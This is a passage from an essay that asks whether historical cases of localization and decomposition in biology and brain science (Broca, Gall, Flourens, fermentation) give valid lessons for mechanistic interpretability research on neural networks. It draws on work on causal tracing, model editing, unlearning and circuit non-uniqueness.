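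Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit in one layer can then override what the others contribute. In their view, causal tracing still shows where a model carries information about a fact, but that is a different question from where a change would be most effective. They studied only simple facts in short English sentences, and no model larger than GPT-J.

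### Later tests of localization

The same problem arises for behaviour more general than recalling a fact. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had found the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and made the model more truthful by adjusting them. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that adjusting those heads worked much better than adjusting 16 random ones, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is localized.

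They then replaced the original adjustment with the best one they could find by further training. The random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as an adjustment that could use every head. When they adjusted just one randomly picked head at a time, 5 of the 24 they tried worked as well as adjusting the whole model, and none of those 5 was good at distinguishing true answers from false. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may be special in some way. But many parts of a model can influence a behaviour, and a successful edit shows only that the edited part is one of them.

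Causal tracing can also give different locations for one fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that, in a demonstration with the Eiffel Tower, tracing pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the sentence was worded. The results still tended to fall in the same general region of the model, so tracing may help find a region even if it can't identify a layer.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes tests on two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Three ways of locating facts, including causal tracing and ablation, agreed closely in both models. In one model, LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best ones to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In the other, Dream, editing worked well over a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was only 0.33. These tests compare layers, whereas Hase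 and colleagues also asked whether tracing could predict editing success for individual facts, so the results do not contradict their main finding. They do show that agreement between several localization methods does not guarantee that the location will be useful for editing.

Some researchers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) describes an editing method that chooses layers this way for six versions of three models, though it adds that the weights in those layers do not store facts in isolation. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) regards editing as strong evidence that researchers can change some knowledge locally, but notes that most of this work concerns simple facts. Given Wang and Veitch's experiment, this claim is best read as being about where researchers can make changes, not where models store knowledge.

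The difficulty in all these studies is that nobody knows where an ordinary model really stores anything. If researchers use one method to find the location and then test a second method against it, they learn only whether the two agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this by choosing the locations themselves. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the phone numbers, birth cities and other personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the available weights. When the model trained on someone's details, only the weights assigned to that person's group could change.

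Boglioni and colleagues then tested unlearning methods, which are supposed to remove information from a model. The leading methods stopped the models from revealing the details, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attackers could recover the information. When the researchers applied a simple method to the correct weights, it erased the details much more thoroughly. So location can matter a great deal for removing information, even if it matters little for overriding an answer.

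The experimenters put the details in definite places, so their result can't show that ordinary training does the same. The chosen weights were also scattered through most of the network, so they form a "part" only in Bechtel and Richardson's broad sense.

Knowing the location may also not be enough if the same weights or activations serve several purposes. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) separates this problem from localization. Its experiments used the same data and three unlearning methods throughout and varied only the model. With every method, models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain. This is close to Simon's point about near decomposability.

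### How many circuits explain one behaviour?

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers who find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour perfectly may assume it is the explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to check nearly every possibility.

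Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either. These two decompositions produce the same behaviour through different intermediate steps.

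Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They then tried out the two main strategies in the field:

- **Find the circuit, then interpret it.** They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logical operations that fitted the activations. There were about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.
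- **Start with an algorithm, then look for it.** They took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the steps. To count as a match, changing the neurons had to have the same effect as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

The activation-replacement test in the second strategy is among the strictest in the field, but it could not show which algorithm the network used or where in the network it ran.

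As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations under the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ. They also tested a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to explain why.

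Williams and colleagues' pluralism would allow several decompositions that serve different purposes, but it does not remove this problem, because Méloux and colleagues found conflicting explanations even with the purpose and level of detail fixed. The problem is more serious for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, because the usual tests may not be able to pick out a unique ideal explanation even if one exists.

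Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same when other things change. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm remained fairly stable during training and across models of different sizes, while the parts that carried it out changed. In such cases researchers may be able to establish the decomposition more confidently than the localization, as Krebs did with the ornithine cycle.

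## Does a lesson for neural networks fail if its historical case is inaccurate?

A sceptic could argue that once historians have corrected Bechtel and Richardson's cases, researchers on neural networks have nothing left to learn from them:

1. The reconstructions are inaccurate in respects that matter to the lessons.
2. A template has authority only if its case happened as told.
3. The lessons have no other support.
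4. So the templates fail, and researchers have no reason to accept the lessons.

None of the historians whose accounts differ from Bechtel and Richardson's has argued that a lesson for neural networks fails if its historical case is inaccurate, and most of them were not thinking about neural networks. The worry is still a natural one. The argument behind it is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

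Whether the premises are true depends on what the case is for. A case may illustrate a claim, making it easier to understand, while the reasons for believing the claim lie elsewhere. It may be used to warn that a certain error is possible, and a single instance is enough to show that. Or it may be used as evidence of how often errors occur, or in what order, and then it is one of the cases counted. Extinct makes the related point that cases can justify philosophical claims in ways other than serving as a base for generalization. The application to neural networks and the verdicts below on particular lessons go beyond what these sources argue.

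### Which inaccuracies matter?

*Pseudohistory and Pseudoscience* (Allchin, 2004) makes the historian's strongest case against tidy reconstructions. Allchin is fairly relaxed about false anecdotes, such as the apple that fell on Newton's head, but he worries about "pseudohistory", which gives readers a wrong idea of how science works even when every fact in it is right.

His main example is an article for biology teachers about William Harvey, who discovered the circulation of the blood. The article claims that Harvey deduced that unseen capillaries must connect the arteries to the veins. But Harvey wrote that blood soaks through pores in the flesh, and he had dissected animals whose blood circulates without any such connection. The article presents the supposed prediction as an excellent example of theory guiding observation, so correcting the mistake leaves the lesson without an example.

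This suggests a test of relevance, though Allchin does not state it in this form. An inaccuracy matters if the case no longer supports the lesson once the false detail is corrected. Broca's colleagues, for instance, hardly reacted when he showed them Leborgne's brain. The case is therefore a poor example of instant persuasion, but it is still a good example of a large lesion that is hard to interpret. The same inaccuracy can matter to one lesson from an episode and be irrelevant to another.

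A historical case must be accurate if it is used as evidence, but not if it is used as an illustration or a warning. Simon's two watchmakers illustrate how subassemblies save work, whether or not the watchmakers existed. An invented case can also warn readers that an error is possible. But if someone counts the episodes in which a single-part explanation came first, the count is wrong if that explanation came second in one of them.

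*Explication Work for Science and Philosophy* distinguishes several things philosophers mean by "historical adequacy", including capturing the historical record, meeting the standards of professional historians, and being relevant to philosophers' questions. It argues that philosophers' preoccupation with the first two is misplaced. This is good advice for someone choosing an illustration, but it goes too far for a claim about the order of events, because only the historical record can support such a claim.

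That leaves the premise that the lessons have no other support, which is true of some lessons and false of others.

### The radio without the history

The lesson that a deficit after damage does not reveal a part's function depends least on accurate history, because Gregory's example of a radio that hums when somebody removes a resistor supports it without a historical case.

In an old radio that runs on mains electricity, a resistor may connect the input of an amplifying valve to a fixed voltage. Without the resistor, the input drifts and picks up the alternating current in nearby wires, which the valve amplifies into an audible hum. The amplifier is working normally, but its input is bad. In a loose sense the resistor had been preventing the hum. But an engineer would say that it sets the input voltage, and nobody could work that out just by listening to the hum.

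Gregory, in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview from 2006, gives the general reason. Once a part is gone, what remains is a different system, and each remaining part works differently because its surroundings have changed. In symbols (which are not Gregory's), let the behaviour of the whole be *F*(*a*, *b*, *c*), where *a*, *b* and *c* are the activities of three parts. Removing the first part does not simply give *F*(0, *b*, *c*). It gives *F*(0, *b*′, *c*′), since the other two parts have changed what they do. The deficit is then

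*F*(*a*, *b*, *c*) − *F*(0, *b*′, *c*′)

which mixes the loss of *a* with the changes in *b* and *c*.

Gregory thought it was very broadly correct to say that vision is in one part of the brain and memory in another. But he objected to working out what each part does from the effects of removing it, and he believed that brain imaging raises much the same problem.

Researchers have a good reason to go on damaging systems anyway, because a system's parts are hard to identify while it works well. In *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, Bechtel and Richardson quote Simon's remark that a bridge in ordinary use is simply a smooth, level surface, and that we learn about its materials only when someone overloads it.

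The most important historical correction for this lesson concerns Broca. Using him as an example of naive inference from damage to function would be unfair, because in his August 1861 paper he carefully separated what Leborgne had lost from what Leborgne had kept. Leborgne's case is also a better warning than Broca knew, since modern scans show damage to a long bundle of fibres as well as to the convolution. Neither correction affects the argument about the radio.

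Experiments on animals also support the lesson. The finch study that Hu and colleagues cite included rats as well. Commenting on the study's importance in The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi said people could have suspected that briefly disturbing one piece of the brain has "effects at a distance", but nobody had shown it so explicitly.

Hu and colleagues also describe an experiment that showed more than a single ablation could. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a planning area on both sides of its brain show a pattern of activity that predicts the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, the pattern shifted and then quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. Apparently, each side can maintain the plan alone, and an undisturbed side can restore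 the other. A researcher who had silenced only one side might have concluded that that side was dispensable.

Attention heads in later layers of a language model can also partly compensate for ablated ones, so evidence from networks could completely replace the historical cases. The sceptic is wrong that this lesson has no other support.

### A wrong list of functions can still find its parts

Gall is the obvious example of how an investigator can start with the wrong functions and still seem to find a place in the brain for each one. Young points out that Gall tried to base his 27 faculties on observation and had good reasons for rejecting the philosophers' lists, though a quick retelling might suggest that he simply made them up.

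The warning still holds after this correction, but the remedy changes. Gall had observed a great many people and animals, so taking categories from data is not enough to avoid his mistake. He had no test that could have shown a proposed match between a faculty and a bump to be wrong, and researchers need one for their own categories.

Precise measurement cannot make a mistaken idea correct. Nineteenth-century craniologists, including Broca, tried to show that skull size reflects intelligence. According to Allchin, they used over 600 instruments and 5,000 measurements. He considers their idea wrong but reasonable, because if mental functions take place in the brain, a larger brain might be expected to have more ability. Researchers can measure every activation in a neural network exactly, which is a great advantage, but they may still be measuring the wrong thing.

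Neural networks provide better-controlled examples of Gall's error than Gall's own work does. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether a noun is plural. Hu and colleagues cite work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and other work which found that a probe's accuracy need not match the property's importance to the model's behaviour. A researcher could therefore probe for a list of grammatical functions and find them all, including some that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses a property, the researcher can change or remove that information and see whether later computations change as expected.

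Nobody yet has the right list of parts for networks either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it naive to divide a network into neurons, attention heads or layers just because its designers built it from them. Williams and colleagues agree that these parts often fail to match meaningful functions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduces a method for dividing a network's weights instead of its activations, but concedes that the best way to decompose a network is not obvious. A footnote adds that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

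This, together with the tens of thousands of interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found in one tiny network, is enough to support the warning without Gall. He is still useful as an illustration because readers will remember an organ for the love of offspring more easily than a probe.

### Does simple localization come first?

The sceptic's objection is much stronger against the claim that research moves from simple localization to integrated systems. That claim is about the order of research stages, so the cases have to serve as evidence for it, and their accuracy matters.

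Bechtel and Richardson summarize the sequence of events in one sentence of *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, writing that Neuberg and Thunberg treated metabolism as "linear and sequential" and that the discovery of coenzymes and their function showed this to be far too simple. But Neuberg's fermentation scheme contained a loop, and Thunberg's suggestion about acetic acid turned his series of reactions into a loop too. Harden and Young had also established the need for a coenzyme by 1906, several years before Neuberg and Kerb proposed their scheme. Bechtel and Richardson could answer that they also meant the function of coenzymes, which biochemists did work out later. Even so, a reader who relied on their sentence would get part of the order wrong.

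The other episodes do not make up for this. Krebs tested a cycle, proposed a linear scheme and then returned to a cycle. In brain science, Flourens had divided the control of movement among several parts decades before Broca looked for a single seat of articulate speech.

The history of interpretability might supply better evidence. Hu and colleagues write that research on image networks followed "a remarkably similar historical path" to neuroscience, from studying single units to studying whole populations. If so, two fields went through the same sequence, although moving from units to populations is not quite the same as moving from simple localization to integration.

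There are two reasons to doubt that this parallel counts for much. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, early attempts to explain networks neuron by neuron were a homage to the neuron doctrine, the theory that individual neurons are the basic units of the nervous system. If researchers on networks began with single neurons because neuroscientists had, then the two sequences are not independent and provide little more evidence than one would. The same paper mentions that Geoffrey Hinton had suggested by 1981 that a network's representations need not line up with its individual neurons. So the more complicated idea was available about thirty years before the visualization studies that begin Hu and colleagues' history of image networks.

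Experiments on networks can't replace the historical evidence, because the claim is about how researchers work. Psychology gives some reason to expect researchers to propose linear models early on, but no reason to expect them to propose a single-part explanation first or an integrated system later.

### Do holists correct localizers?

Older histories of brain science describe expert opinion as swinging back and forth. In the version Tizard reports, it alternates between localizing functions and treating the brain as a single unit, so that what most experts believe in one generation looks unorthodox in the next. If this were right, researchers who localize functions in neural networks should expect holists to correct them. Tizard herself warned that the distinction between the two views can be exaggerated.

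The historical corrections that matter are about who was a localizer and who was a holist. Flourens and Franz both localized some functions, and Hughlings Jackson probably never debated Broca in public. We can't count how often holists corrected localizers if we can't tell who the holists were.

Even if the historical case is inaccurate, someone who assigns functions to parts may still overlook how the parts interact. Neural networks provide separate evidence for this warning, since ablating one attention head can change what other heads do.

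Corrections in interpretability do not fit the pendulum well either. Hase and colleagues used the localizers' own methods, causal tracing and editing, to show that causal tracing was a poor guide to where an edit would work. Flourens likewise argued against Gall by cutting out parts of the brain. Hu and colleagues treat neurons, circuits and populations as compatible descriptions at different scales. Sorting today's researchers into two camps would repeat what Tizard objected to.

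### One attention head

An invented experiment shows how a warning can survive when a prediction from the same history does not. Suppose a language model has to complete the sentence "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the change to". The right answer is "Anna". To see how strongly the model prefers it, researchers subtract the model's score for "Ben" from its score for "Anna" and call the result *d*. If the model chooses only between the two names, the probability of "Anna" is

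1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*))

The researchers then interfere with one attention head, H, in two ways:

| What they do to head H | *d* | Probability of "Anna" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 4.0 | 98% |
| Set its activation to zero | −1.0 | 27% |
| Replace its activation with its average over thousands of unrelated sentences | 3.6 | 97% |

Replacing H's output with its average over unrelated sentences restores nearly all of the model's preference, even though that average contains no information about Anna or Ben. This suggests that some later head picks out the name and needs a fairly constant input from H to work properly. H would then resemble the resistor that holds the amplifier's input at a fixed voltage. The remaining difference of 0.4 may mean that H also carries a little information about the names. A researcher who only set H to zero might instead conclude that H picks out the right name.

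This warning holds whatever happened in nineteenth-century Paris. It requires only two explanations of H that both predict the drop at zero but predict different results for the average. Hu and colleagues recommend the same procedure in general terms, which is to state what operation a part is supposed to perform and then derive predictions that can distinguish this account from its rivals.

Now suppose the researcher reasons from Bechtel and Richardson's stages instead. Because the simple localization in H has failed, she expects to find a chain of heads next and an integrated system in the end, so she stops looking for a single head that produces most of the behavior. Nothing in the results supports this. One later head might produce nearly all of the behavior, which would be another simple localization. The behavior might also depend on a few heads, or on so many that listing them explains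 little. To prefer one of these outcomes on historical grounds, she would have to know that research usually goes through the stages, and the corrected cases do not show that.

The last stage may not be possible in the form she expects. While a standard transformer computes its next word, information passes through the layers in only one direction, so a later head can't adjust an earlier one the way the late stages of a radio turn the early ones up or down. Only the word the model produces goes back in as input. The heads may still depend heavily on one another, because they were trained together, but this kind of integration is different from the circulation of phosphate in yeast.

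### What an idealized case can teach, and what it leaves out

Defenders of Bechtel and Richardson could say that this is too high a standard of historical accuracy. Physicists learn from frictionless planes even though none exist. An idealized case may even be more instructive than an accurate one, because it leaves out details that made no difference to the reasoning.

In *Caricatures, Myths, and White Lies*, Walsh and Currie (2015) defend a limited version of this view for the teaching of philosophy. They draw on the philosopher Michael Strevens's account of idealization in causal explanation to distinguish caricatures from myths. A caricature distorts the historical record but either improves students' understanding of the past or makes no difference to it. A myth undermines that understanding, even if it helps students in some other way, and Walsh and Currie consider it unjustified.

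They did not discuss Bechtel and Richardson's cases, but their distinction fits them quite well. The single-enzyme stage of fermentation is a caricature because it leaves out Buchner's doubts and his critics but still shows readers what he proposed. Placing Flourens under "The Rejection of Mechanism" is closer to a myth, because it makes his experiments on the parts of the brain hard to understand. An interpretability researcher who wants to understand networks, not the past, can reasonably ignore such errors if she takes one lesson from the case and never returns to it. But if she uses the case as a template, she will return to it for guidance on new questions, and some of the answers may depend on what the myth gets wrong.

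The material left out of an inaccurate history may be the more useful lesson, and this is a better argument for historians than the demand for accuracy. Allchin gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, whose hand-washing rule greatly reduced deaths from fever in a Vienna maternity ward in the mid-1800s. Popular accounts blame prejudice for his colleagues' resistance. Allchin thinks many of them may have had good reasons for caution, because Semmelweis could not identify the cause of the disease, and a mistaken idea of the cause might have stopped doctors from looking for the real one. Readers of the popular accounts don't learn how sensible people came to doubt a correct result.

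The history behind Bechtel and Richardson's cases includes similar details. Flourens had no standard test of what an injured animal could still do, and he had Cuvier's support. Broca kept the minutes of the meetings where he spoke.

All of these probably have counterparts in research on networks, though the historians do not draw the comparison. Williams and colleagues urge interpretability researchers to use behavioural data as well as internal measurements when they propose mechanisms, and the same advice would have helped Flourens. Instruments also matter in network research, where Hu and colleagues report that the results of activation patching can vary with how researchers corrupt the input and score the output. The people who publish a circuit usually write the only account of how they found it, so readers may never learn how many other decompositions they tried.

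Reputation can also affect which examples a field relies on. Bolinska and Martin argue that philosophers acquired their stock of historical cases somewhat haphazardly, and that many became standard for reasons largely unrelated to their suitability. The handful of sentences and facts that researchers use to try out new interpretability methods could become standard in the same way.

Defenders of idealized cases can reply that these are only more warnings, which invented examples could also illustrate. That is true once somebody has noticed the problem, but an invented example contains only what its author thought to include. Someone inventing a story about fermentation to teach decomposition would probably not think of the enzymes missing from Harden and Young's yeast juice. Bechtel thinks the absence of those enzymes led Harden and Young to exclude a real intermediate. A network researcher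 who runs part of a model on its own could go wrong in the same way.
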